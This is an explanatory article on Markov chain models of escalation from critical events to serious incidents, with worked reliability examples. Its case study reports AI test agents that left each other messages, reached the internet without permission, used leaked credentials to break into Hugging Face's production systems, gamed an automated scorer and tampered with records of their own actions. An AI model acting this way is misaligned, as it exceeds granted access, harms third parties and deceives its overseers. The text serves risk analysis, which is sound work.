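# Markov chain models of how critical events in AI systems escalate to serious incidents

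## Critical events, serious incidents and the probability of escalation

A Markov chain model of escalation estimates how likely a failure in a system is to end in serious harm, and how soon. The analyst lists the states the system can be in, from normal operation through increasingly serious trouble to the harm itself, and estimates how fast it moves between them. Reliability engineers have long applied the method to machines and industrial plant. They usually use a continuous-time Markov chain, a random process over separate states in which the next move depends only on the present state and can occur at any moment.

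A *critical event* is one in which a safeguard has failed or a system has crossed a limit, but serious harm has not yet followed. A *serious incident* is the severe outcome whose probability the analyst wants to estimate. The analyst has to define this outcome before building the model. The *escalation probability* is the probability that a critical event ends in a serious incident, by a stated time or eventually.

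### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands to a computer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both long accounts of the incident, appeared on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second account with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but their data came from OpenAI, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

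According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May on an internal server meant only to supply software packages. Some of these agents were stuck on tasks that needed files they could not reach. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed part of this at about the same time. On 26 June agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, obtained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until the server failed under the load late on 4 July. On 5 July staff discovered the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service on 6 July, and cybersecurity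 tests resumed on 7 July.

The second round went faster. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website, and later that day agents set up new message boards. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. At 04:38 on 11 July an agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production machine, and at 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on such a machine for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters.

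OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR counted about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. As far as METR could tell from their written reasoning, the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks with no legitimate solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have none.

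Hugging Face ended the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the test, knew that its agents were involved. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped all at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still not knowing whose agents they were. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after a new alert about agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the next day.

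Secondary accounts give slightly different dates from OpenAI's report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The second difference is mostly a matter of definition, because Hugging Face included the agents' preparations on a third party's computers and OpenAI counted only the breach itself. Measuring how long an escalation took requires first deciding whether to include such preparations.

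### Where the law draws the line

Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares this definition with the Act's broader notion of systemic risk in general-purpose models, which also includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. An incident is serious under Article 3(49) only if one of the listed outcomes has occurred, so a failed safeguard that leads to none of them does not count.

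Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the Union market to report such incidents. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), general-purpose models with systemic risk fall under a separate duty in Article 55, and those reports go to the AI Office. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is doubtful that Article 73 would have brought the case into any register.

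The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident", which sounds like "critical event" but has a different meaning. It mostly covers completed harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or after someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers one case that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the category mixes outcomes with warnings, a count of critical safety incidents could not serve as the number of either critical events or serious incidents. It is unclear whether the agents' conduct in July would qualify. METR found that they tampered with records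 of their own actions, but in the cases it saw they reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines two terms that come closer to fitting a model of escalation. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A critical event is narrower than a hazard, since a safeguard must already have failed or a system must already have crossed a limit. A serious incident is narrower than an OECD incident, which can be minor.

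The interpretation of the Hugging Face case depends on how "serious incident" is defined. If the term means unauthorised control of another company's production systems, a critical event became a serious incident on 11 July. This is much less certain under the stricter definition in Article 3(49). The companies report no injuries and no irreversible disruption, and according to the reconstruction Schneier quotes, the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. An analyst using Article 3(49) might record the same events as an escalation that people stopped in time.

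### Frequency, escalation and the chance of a serious incident in a year

Discussions of AI risk often confuse three quantities. The first is the frequency with which critical events begin, such as twenty a year. The second is the escalation probability, the chance that a critical event that has already begun becomes a serious incident. The third is the probability of at least one serious incident in a year, which depends on the other two.

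Suppose a developer has twenty critical events a year and each has a 2% chance of escalating, independently of the others. The expected number of serious incidents is then 0.4 a year, and the probability of at least one is about 33%. People will form very different impressions of the same developer depending on whether they hear the 2% or the 33%. The yearly probability also grows with the amount of activity it covers, and is about 98% for ten such developers combined.

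The apparent escalation probability can fall without the developer's systems becoming any safer. Suppose better monitoring leads the developer to record 200 critical events a year instead of 20, mostly trivial ones it used to miss. If serious incidents stay at 0.4 a year, the apparent probability drops from 2% to 0.2%. It can also be inflated if a company logs only the alarming cases. Comparing two developers therefore means little unless both use the same threshold for a critical event and look equally hard for such events.

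The probability of a serious incident in a given year also depends on whether incidents are independent. If they come in groups of four because a single flaw exposes four victims at once, and the average is still 0.4 a year, the chance of a year with at least one falls to about 10%, but any such year has at least four.

In the Hugging Face case, the estimated probability of escalation depends heavily on what is counted as a critical event. Counting each agent on the message board separately gives about 700 escalations out of 1,200, or 58%. That figure would be meaningless as an escalation probability for the next test, because the agents recruited one another. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, most of them after seeing what others had achieved. Counting one critical event is more sensible, or two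 if the shutdown of 5 July closed the first. The estimate also depends on the time limit. If July is treated as a continuation of June and time is counted from the alert of 27 June, the event had not reached Hugging Face's production systems after ten days but had done so after fifteen.

### States, rates and the memoryless assumption

A *state* is one of the distinct situations that the system can be in under a model. The analyst chooses the states, and a good choice groups moments with the same prospects. The table shows one way to divide the Hugging Face case into states. The times come from OpenAI's chronology, except for the end of the last row, which is the time of the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

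| State | Entered (UTC) | Left (UTC) | Time spent | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are administrators of the package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July, after 19:50 | about 9 days | Staff take the server offline |
| Server rebuilt, no known breach | 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours | Agents reach the internet |
| Internet access, Hugging Face production not breached | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | 77 hours | Hugging Face machine discloses data |
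| Internal data exposed | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, 16:07 | 11.5 hours | Agents run commands there |
| Agents run commands at Hugging Face | 11 July, 16:07 | 13 July, 14:14 | 46 hours | Hugging Face locks them out |

A *transition rate* is the expected number of moves from one state to another per unit of time spent in the first. Engineers collect these rates in a table called the rate matrix. If agents in many tests had spent a total of 200 days with unauthorised internet access and had gone on to breach an outside company four times, the estimated rate would be 0.02 a day. The 77 hours in the third row would give a rate of about 0.3 a day, but that estimate is nearly useless because the case was recorded only because it ended badly, and nobody has published how many hours other agents spent in the same position without breaching anything.

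An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves. Serious harm is the natural candidate, since a death or the theft of data cannot be undone. A model also needs a state for events that have been contained, but it is harder to tell when an event is over. The rebuilt server would have looked like containment on 6 July, but it lasted two days. If an analyst had closed the file then, the critical event would have been recorded as ending safely, and the estimated escalation probability would be too low.

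The *memoryless assumption* states that neither the path to a state nor the time already spent in it affects what happens next. This makes the calculations easy because each transition rate is constant. It also means that two systems in the same state have the same probabilities for what happens next, so the rebuilt server of 6 July should have been as safe as any other server with the same protections. But OpenAI points out that the agents that devised the new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had gone through training while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. Wiping the server did not remove whatever the model had learned. OpenAI does not show that this training caused the quick relapse, and the launch of tens of thousands of agents at once might explain it on its own. If the training did matter, "server rebuilt" was two states, one for models with that history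 and one for models without it, and a chain that merged them would give the wrong rate for both.

It remains an open question, partly for practical reasons, whether a Markov chain can give a usable estimate of the probability that a critical event in an AI system becomes a serious incident. Serious incidents are few, and records seldom show how much time or how many attempts passed without one. Developers also retrain their models and change their defences after each event, as OpenAI did in July, so a rate measured before such a change may not hold after it.

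## States, transition rates and absorbing states in reliability engineering

### The rate matrix and competing transitions

Engineers specify a continuous-time Markov chain by listing its states and the transition rates between them. If the rate from state i to state j is q_ij per hour, a system in state i has a probability of about q_ij × h of moving to state j during a short interval of h hours. A rate of 0.001 per hour therefore means about a one-in-a-thousand chance of that transition during the next hour, whatever happened before.

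The *rate matrix* Q has one row and one column for each state. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the rate q_ij. The diagonal entry of row i is minus the total rate of leaving state i, so each row sums to zero. An absorbing state has a row of zeros because the system never leaves it.

The memoryless assumption also implies that the time spent in a state follows an exponential distribution, as Lundteigen and Rausand derive in *Markov Methods*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If the total exit rate is q per hour, the probability of still being in the state after t hours is e^(−qt), and the average stay is 1/q hours.

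A chain can often move from one state to any of several others. Suppose that agents with unauthorised internet access breach an outside company at a rate of 0.02 a day, and that staff shut such agents down at a rate of 0.18 a day. Each move has a random waiting time, and the chain makes the move with the shortest one. For the breach to come first, at time t, its waiting time must be t and the shutdown's must be longer. The probability density for this is 0.02e^(−0.02t) × e^(−0.18t), which equals 0.02e^(−0.2t). Integrating over all t gives 0.02/0.2, so the probability that the breach comes first is 10%. In general, the probability that the chain moves next from state i to state j is the transition rate q_ij divided by the total exit rate of state i.

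*Continuous Time Markov Chain* (Trivedi and Bobbio, 2017) applies the same rule to a component that can fail either dangerously or safely. In the agent example, the rule gives an escalation probability of 10%. If staff shut agents down twice as fast, the probability would drop to 0.02/0.38, or about 5%, even though the agents would be just as inclined to break in.

The average stay in this state is five days, whether the case ends in a breach or a shutdown. Analysts can check this against the records. If breaches usually came within hours and shutdowns after a week, a single state with two constant rates would describe the cases poorly.

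### Two units with repair

The standard example in reliability engineering is a system of two identical units, such as two pumps or two servers, either of which can do the work alone. Each unit fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour. Repairing a failed unit takes ten hours on average, so the repair rate is 0.1 per hour. The system fails when both units are down, and the model treats this state as absorbing. The matrix below gives the transition rates per hour.

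| From / to | Both working | One failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| One failed | 0.1 | −0.101 | 0.001 |
| Both failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate in the first row is 0.002 because either of the two units can fail. The mean time to system failure comes from *first-step equations*, which split the wait into the time until the next move and the time that remains after it. Let A be the mean time to system failure when both units are working, and B the mean time when one has failed:

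A = 1/0.002 + B = 500 + B

B = 1/0.101 + (0.1/0.101) × A ≈ 9.9 + 0.990 × A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 51,500 hours, or almost six years, and B = 51,000 hours. Counting cycles of failure and repair is a more intuitive way to find A. Once one unit has failed, the other fails before the repair is finished in one case out of 101, so the system goes through 101 cycles on average. Each cycle takes about 510 hours, which gives a total of about 51,500 hours.

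If the loss of one unit counts as a critical event and the loss of both as the serious incident, there are about 17 critical events a year and the escalation probability is about 1%.

With a failure rate of λ and a repair rate of μ, the mean time until both units have failed is (3λ + μ)/(2λ²), which also follows from the equations in PTC's software manual *Reliability*. Without repair, μ is zero and the mean time falls to 1,500 hours, with 500 until one unit fails and another 1,000 until the other does. Most of this system's safety therefore comes from the repair crew. If repairs took twenty hours instead of ten, the mean time would fall to 26,500 hours.

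Although the mean time to failure is 51,500 hours, or about six years, the probability that the system fails within the first year is about 16%. Analysts calculate such probabilities over time by solving the Kolmogorov forward equations, a set of differential equations built from Q.

### A cause that both units share

The example so far assumes that the units fail independently of each other. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several units at once, as a flood or a faulty software update might. Suppose that such an event strikes while both units are working at a rate of 0.00005 per hour, or once in 20,000 hours. The matrix then has a direct route from "both working" to "both failed", and the first equation becomes:

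A = 1/0.00205 + (0.002/0.00205) × B ≈ 488 + 0.976 × B

The second equation stays the same. The mean time to system failure falls from 51,500 hours to about 14,600, and the probability of failure within the first year rises from 16% to about 45%. The shared cause is twenty times rarer than the failure of a given unit, but it accounts for about 72% of system failures. Faster repair also helps much less. Doubling the repair rate would almost double the original 51,500 hours but raise the 14,600 hours only to about 16,800.

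Lundteigen and Rausand also allow the shared cause to produce a failure when one unit is already down, which brings the mean time to about 14,400 hours. In their own three-unit example, they assume that one-tenth of each unit's failures come from the shared cause. With that fraction, the mean time for the two units here would be about 8,600 hours.

Safeguards around an AI system can share a weakness. Two monitors that run on the same language model may well miss the same disguised action, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities would then make the pair look far safer than it is.

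### Choosing the states

The states of a Markov chain have to be mutually exclusive, so that the system is in only one of them at a time. "Agents have internet access" and "monitoring is switched off" cannot be two states of one chain, because both can be true at once. The analyst has to define each state as a combination of such conditions instead. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 states.

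Häring, Sandela and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically resolving and abstracting Markov models for system resilience analysis*, show that a Markov model with many states can still provide little information. They describe automated driving by ten components and conditions, from object detection to weather, each with two possible values. The system can reach 925 of the combinations. When they raised one failure rate by several orders of magnitude, almost all the long-run probability collected in a single state. The model gave no further detail about that state, and the hundreds of others contributed almost nothing. They propose splitting such a state and merging unimportant ones as the calculation proceeds, but the analyst must then decide how to distribute the old state's probability among the new ones.

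The states also have to be exhaustive. If a model has no state for an intrusion whose outcome is unknown, the analyst must either drop such cases or guess where they belong, and both choices can distort the estimated transition rates.

States must also be observable, but how soon depends on what the model is used for. To estimate rates, investigators only need to work out afterwards when the system entered and left each state, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face intrusion. Forecasting during an event requires knowing the current state. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the intrusion until 20 July, so any forecast it made on 12 July would have started from the wrong state.

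Finally, the situations that a state covers must be alike enough to share the same rates.

### When an analyst may merge states

The exact version of this last requirement is called *lumpability*. Suppose that an analyst sorts the states of a chain into groups and wants to treat each group as one state. Take any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group C, and any other group D. The total rate from s₁ into D must equal the total rate from s₂ into D:

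Σ q(s₁, s) = Σ q(s₂, s), where both sums run over all states s in D

The condition has to hold for every such pair and every other group, but it does not restrict the rates between states of the same group. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call it ordinary lumpability in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*. They credit the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell with the central result, that the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the condition holds.

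The two-unit example relies on this. It has four states if the model tracks which unit has failed. The two states with one failed unit both lead to "both working" at a rate of 0.1 and to "both failed" at a rate of 0.001, so merging them into "one failed" doesn't affect the probabilities of the other states. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a similar example of daily weather, where rain and snow can merge into "bad weather" because sunshine is equally likely to follow either.

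The two states can't be merged accurately if the units have different failure rates. Suppose unit 1 still fails at 0.001 per hour, but unit 2 is a cheap spare that fails at 0.01. The system then moves to "both failed" at a rate of 0.01 if unit 1 has failed, but only 0.001 if the spare has. With repair at 0.1 in both cases, the escalation probability is about 9% if unit 1 fails first and about 1% if the spare does. The merged state "one failed" has no single correct rate because the rate depends on which unit has failed. The average escalation probability over all first failures is about 1.7%, since the spare is usually the first to fail, but this understates the risk by a factor of about five when unit 1 is known to have failed first.

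The state "server rebuilt" in the Hugging Face case would fail the condition in the same way if the models' training history affected the rate of new breaches. Few real systems satisfy the condition exactly, so an analyst has to show that the differences within each group are too small to matter for the quantity of interest.

### Absorbing by nature or by choice

Some states are absorbing because the system cannot in fact leave them. Once outsiders have copied confidential data, the owner can change passwords and fix the vulnerability but cannot make the data secret again. *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* (Nardin, Marelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the collapse of a building the same way. Its rate matrix contains damage rates, for transitions to worse states, and repair rates, for transitions back. Only the row for collapse is all zeros, which means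 that no transition leads out of it. The paper introduces this model because the usual method implicitly assumes that every building returns to its undamaged state immediately after each earthquake.

A service outage is temporary, but an analyst can still treat "service down" as an absorbing state to calculate how long it will take until the first outage. Lundteigen and Rausand do this when they calculate the mean time to first failure. They delete every transition out of the failed states, including repairs that would happen in reality. This doesn't change the answer, because nothing that happens after the first failure affects when it occurred.

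Those transitions have to stay in the model if it is used to calculate how much of the time the service is down. Yin, in lecture slides from the same university, models two identical units with a single repair crew that keeps working after both have failed. With the rates of the earlier example, such a system would be down for about 0.02% of the time, or 1.7 hours a year. The earlier figure of 51,500 hours describes the same equipment. It is more useful if a single outage could kill a patient, while the annual downtime is more useful if an outage only delays work.

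The "contained" state is nearly always absorbing because the analyst defines it that way. The analyst may decide, for example, that a critical event is over after thirty days without further trouble. Under that rule, rebuilding OpenAI's server on 6 July would not have counted as containment.

### Cascading failures in power grids

Blackouts resemble the escalation of AI incidents in that a small failure can either stop or spread. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail in turn. *Stochastic Analysis of Cascading-Failure Dynamics in Power Grids* (Rahnamay-Naeini, Wang and colleagues, 2014) models this process as a continuous-time Markov chain. The chain tracks only the number of failed lines, the largest capacity among those lines (in five classes) and whether the cascade has stopped. For the paper's main test case, a standard model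 grid with 186 lines, this gives at most 1,860 states, whereas recording whether each line was working would require 2^186, or about 10^56.

In every state where the cascade is still running, either it stops or one more line fails. All the stopped states are absorbing, whether operators contained the cascade after two failures or the whole grid blacked out. Harm depends on how many lines have failed by then, so it can't be inferred from absorption alone. The model computes the probability of each final number of failed lines and the probability of reaching a given number by a given time.

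The researchers estimated the probability of each next step from 1,000 simulated cascades that began with two or three random line failures. The probability that a cascade stops is fairly high at first, falls to about 5% as failures accumulate, and rises again when much of the grid has already failed or has split into separate islands. An analyst who assumed a constant probability of stopping would miss the middle phase, when a cascade is most likely to continue.

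The final size of the cascades depends strongly on how the grid is run. When the true capacity of the lines is 25% below what the control centre assumes and operators can disconnect any customer to relieve the grid, the average cascade involves about four lines. When true capacity is 35% below the assumed value and operators cannot disconnect 20% of demand, the average is about 61 lines. Total demand is 70% of generating capacity in both cases. *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, by Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, also includes operators' mistakes in a Markov model.

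The timing is less convincing than the final sizes. Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues convert probabilities into rates by dividing them all by a quarter of a minute, a typical gap between failures in past blackouts. Because the probabilities of the possible next steps sum to one, every unfinished state in their model has the same average stay of 15 seconds. In the North American blackout of August 2003, however, lines failed at about 1.4 a minute in the early phase and 18 a minute later. The final sizes are unaffected because they depend only on the probabilities.

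Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues checked the predicted sizes against a second set of simulations, not used to build the model, and found good agreement. Both sets came from the same simulator, so the check supports the reduction to three variables but cannot show that the simulator resembles a real grid. They also rely on this check instead of proving lumpability. Their comparison with real blackouts is only qualitative. For instance, in the less stressed setting, cascades become rarer with size at roughly the exponential rate that another researcher found in outage records.

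Other models of cascades differ in where their rates come from. *A Kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Simulating Cascading Transmission Line Failure* (2019) derives them from the physics of a grid under small random disturbances, and again reports only a qualitative likeness to real cascades. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) treats each set of failed components as a separate state and uses power-flow calculations to find the probability of each next failure. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019) uses a utility's outage records instead. AI agents have no known equivalent of the power-flow equations, so their rates have to come from records, tests or expert judgement.

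### The availability of an AI system that retrains

*Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, by Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko, uses a continuous-time Markov chain to calculate an AI system's *availability*, the probability that it can work at a given moment. The simpler model has four states: fully working, working with reduced accuracy, making wrong decisions, and retraining. Changes in incoming data lead to reduced accuracy at a rate of 0.01, critical failures lead straight to wrong decisions at 0.005, and retraining restores the system at 0.5. The model counts the first two states as available. Over time, availability settles at 0.893, and the system spends about 2.7% of its time making wrong decisions and 7.9% retraining.

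These results depend on a questionable unit. The paper labels the rates as yearly, but its descriptions of them only make sense per hour. For example, a restoration rate of 0.5 stands for a retraining that takes two hours. The paper describes the planned retraining rate of 0.033 as once a month, but per hour it means once every 30 hours. With truly monthly retraining and the other rates unchanged, availability would be about 0.94. The paper concludes that retraining is the main limit on availability and recommends doing it less often, but much of retraining's effect on availability comes from the unit.

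A second model allows the system to improve. It contains three copies of the set of states, with lower degradation rates in the later copies, and the system can move to the next copy after retraining. This is a simple way to let retraining change the rates while keeping them constant within each state. Availability settles at about 0.899. Kharchenko and colleagues describe the second model as more accurate and cite its higher availability as confirmation, but higher availability is not evidence of accuracy, and they compare neither model with records from a working system. The difference between the two models is also several times smaller than the effect of the mistaken unit.

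Neither model has an absorbing state, so neither can give an escalation probability. In both, a system that makes wrong decisions always returns to work after retraining, whatever harm those decisions caused. An analyst could add an absorbing state for serious harm and a rate at which wrong decisions lead to it. In the four-state model, retraining ends a period of wrong decisions at a rate of 0.2 per hour. If wrong decisions caused serious harm at a rate of 0.002 per hour, about 1% of these periods would escalate. The 0.002 is invented, and Kharchenko and colleagues do not estimate this rate.

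## The Kolmogorov forward equations and the probability of absorption

The Kolmogorov forward equations describe how the probability of each state changes over time. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published them in 1931. He started from chains that move in discrete steps and extended the theory to chains that can move at any moment. The name "forward equation" comes from a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller.

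### Probability flowing in and out of a state

Let p_j(t) be the probability that the system is in state j at time t, and let q_j be the total rate of leaving that state. The system can be in state j a short interval h later in two ways. Either it was there already and stayed, which has a probability of about 1 − q_j h, or it was in some other state i and moved, which has a probability of about q_ij h. Adding these up gives:

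p_j(t + h) ≈ p_j(t)(1 − q_j h) + Σ p_i(t) q_ij h, where the sum runs over all states i other than j

The approximation leaves out the chance of two or more moves within the interval. That chance is proportional to h², so it becomes negligible as h shrinks. Subtracting p_j(t) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives the forward equation for state j:

dp_j/dt = Σ p_i q_ij − p_j q_j

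LibreTexts' *The Kolmogorov Differential Equations* explains that the sum is the rate at which probability flows into state j, and the last term is the rate at which it flows out. Each state has one such equation. If p is the row vector of state probabilities, the equations combine into dp/dt = pQ, because the diagonal entries of Q are the exit rates with a minus sign. Each row of Q sums to zero, so the total probability stays at 1.

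The backward equation, dP/dt = QP, describes how the table P(t) changes over time, where P(t) gives the probability of being in each state at time t from each possible starting state. It is derived by considering what happens at the start of the period instead of the end. For a chain with finitely many states, the forward and backward equations both hold and have the same solution, as the lecture notes *cts time markov chains* and *Forward and backward equations* explain.

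### A critical event with four states

The following chain describes a single critical event, with rates invented for illustration. The event begins in state K, in which a safeguard has failed but the effects remain inside the developer's systems. It can then move to U, in which it has an unresolved effect outside those systems. The event ends either in C, when staff have contained it, or in S, a serious incident. The matrix gives the rates per hour.

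| From / to | K | U | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: critical event open | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| U: effect outside, unresolved | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C: contained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S: serious incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flow of probability is easier to picture with 1,000 such events that begin at the same moment. During the first six minutes, or 0.1 hours, about 90 of them move to C and 10 to U, which leaves 900 in K. During the next six minutes, 81 of those 900 move to C and 9 to U. Of the 10 already in U, an average of 0.4 move to C and 0.1 to S. Repeating this step until two hours have passed puts 8.1 events in S. The exact answer is 8.0, and shorter steps would give a closer result.

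To find the exact answer, an analyst can solve the equations one at a time, because no event ever returns to an earlier state. Nothing flows into K, so its equation is dp_K/dt = −p_K. Since the event starts there, the solution is p_K = e^(−t), with t in hours. The equation for U has one flow in and one flow out:

dp_U/dt = 0.1e^(−t) − 0.5p_U

Multiplying both sides by e^(0.5t) turns this into a statement about a single product, d(p_U e^(0.5t))/dt = 0.1e^(−0.5t). Integrating from zero gives:

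p_U = 0.2(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−t))

Probability flows into S only from U, at a rate of 0.1p_U. Integrating once more gives the probability of a serious incident by time t:

p_S = 0.02(1 − 2e^(−0.5t) + e^(−t)) = 0.02(1 − e^(−0.5t))²

The remaining probability belongs to C. The table shows how the probabilities develop.

| Hours since the start | K | U | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 4.8% | 58.1% | 0.3% |
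| 2 | 13.5% | 4.7% | 81.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 98% | 2% |

The escalation probability is therefore 0.8% by two hours, 1.5% by four hours and 2% eventually. An analyst who closed every file after two hours would see only 40% of the serious incidents these events eventually cause. A serious incident is impossible at the very beginning, because the event has to pass through U first. Serious incidents are most frequent after about 83 minutes, when the probability of being in U peaks at 5%.

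Suppose that staff know an event is still open but cannot tell whether it is in K or U. Its probability of ending in S is 2% at the start, about 7% if it is still open after two hours, and 12% if it is still open after four. The probability rises even though the transition rates are constant, because most events in K end quickly. The longer an event stays open, the more likely it is to be in U, where one event in five ends in S. Either a memoryless chain with a hidden state or holding times that are not exponential can produce this pattern, so the pattern alone does not rule out a memoryless chain.

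### The matrix exponential and how to compute it

Solving the equations one at a time works only for simple chains. For any finite chain with constant rates, the solution is:

p(t) = p(0)e^(Qt)

Here p(0) contains the starting probabilities, and e^(Qt) is the *matrix exponential*, defined by the same series as the ordinary exponential: I + Qt + (Qt)²/2! + (Qt)³/3! + ⋯, where I is the identity matrix. Differentiating the series term by term gives e^(Qt)Q, so p(t) satisfies the forward equations.

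*Forward and backward equations* also lists the rule e^(A+B) = e^A e^B, but omits the condition AB = BA. The condition holds when both matrices are multiples of the same Q, so an analyst can calculate the probabilities after two hours and continue from there. It usually fails for two different rate matrices. If staff change their defences after two hours, the analyst has to use the old matrix for the first two hours and then apply the new one to the resulting probabilities.

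Summing the series directly on a computer can give a badly wrong answer. After 24 hours the probability that the example event is still in K is e^(−24), or about 4 in 100 billion. To reach this number, the series adds and subtracts terms as large as 2.1 billion, so the rounding errors are far larger than the answer. There are many alternatives. In a well-known 1978 paper, Moler and Van Loan reviewed "nineteen dubious ways" to compute the exponential of a matrix. *Leveraging Uniformization and Sparsity for Estimation and Computation* (2024) points out that they were considering general matrices, while a rate matrix has a special structure that makes the task easier.

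The method that uses this structure is *uniformization*, which *Multi-step Uniformization with Steady-State Detection in Nonstationary M/M/s Queuing Systems* (2014) traces to a 1953 publication by Jensen. It replaces the chain with a clock that ticks at random moments, at a constant average rate Λ at least as high as the fastest exit rate. At each tick the system either moves or stays where it is, with the probabilities in the matrix P = I + Q/Λ. The number of ticks by time t has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of independent random events in a fixed period. The state probabilities are therefore an average over the possible numbers of ticks:

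p(t) = Σ e^(−Λt) (Λt)^n/n! × p(0)Pⁿ, where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on

In the four-state example the fastest exit rate is 1 per hour, so one tick per hour is enough. At a tick, an event in K moves to U with probability 0.1 and to C with probability 0.9. An event in U stays there with probability 0.5, moves to C with probability 0.4 and to S with probability 0.1. The probability of having reached S is zero after one tick, 1% after two, 1.5% after three and 1.75% after four. Weighting these figures by the probability of each number of ticks in two hours gives 0.8%, as before.

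No term in this sum is negative, so large numbers never have to cancel. Eslamimehr (2026) proves in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* that the error from stopping the sum early is at most the probability that more ticks occur than the calculation includes. In the example, ten ticks keep the error below one in 100,000 over two hours. Eslamimehr uses the method to model what companies lose when they have to stop using a software component, and reports that its results agree with a direct matrix exponential to within 10⁻¹³. This agreement shows only that the program solves the equations correctly, and the paper's case data are synthetic.

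The choice of method matters more for larger chains. According to *Computing performability measures in Markov chains by means of matrix functions* (2018), the number of operations needed to compute the matrix exponential directly is proportional to the cube of the number of states. Stepping through the differential equations can also be difficult when some rates are much faster than others. Models of AI incidents are likely to have this problem, since critical events might begin a few times a year and then develop within minutes. Uniformization also becomes slower in such cases, because its clock must tick at least as fast as the fastest rate over the whole period. A year at one tick per hour takes about 8,760 ticks, which is trivial for four states but not for millions.

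A solution of the forward equations is usually a sum of exponentials that decay at different rates. In the system of two units with repair, one exponential dies out within a couple of days, while the other decays at about 0.0000194 per hour. After a year, or 8,760 hours, the slow one has fallen to e^(−0.170), or 84.4%. The probability of system failure within the year is therefore 15.6% (given earlier as about 16%). Nardin and colleagues use the same decomposition for damaged buildings, where the slowest exponential determines how quickly a building approaches collapse.

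### Eventual probabilities and durations by matrix inversion

An analyst who needs only the eventual probabilities and the average duration can skip the calculation over time. The method divides Q into blocks. The block T contains the rates among the transient states K and U, including the diagonal entries, and the block D contains the rates from those states into C and S:

| | T: to K | T: to U | D: to C | D: to S |
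|---|---|---|---|---|
| From K | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| From U | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Inverting −T gives the following matrix:

| (−T)⁻¹ | K | U |
|---|---|---|
| From K | 1 | 0.2 |
| From U | 0 | 2 |

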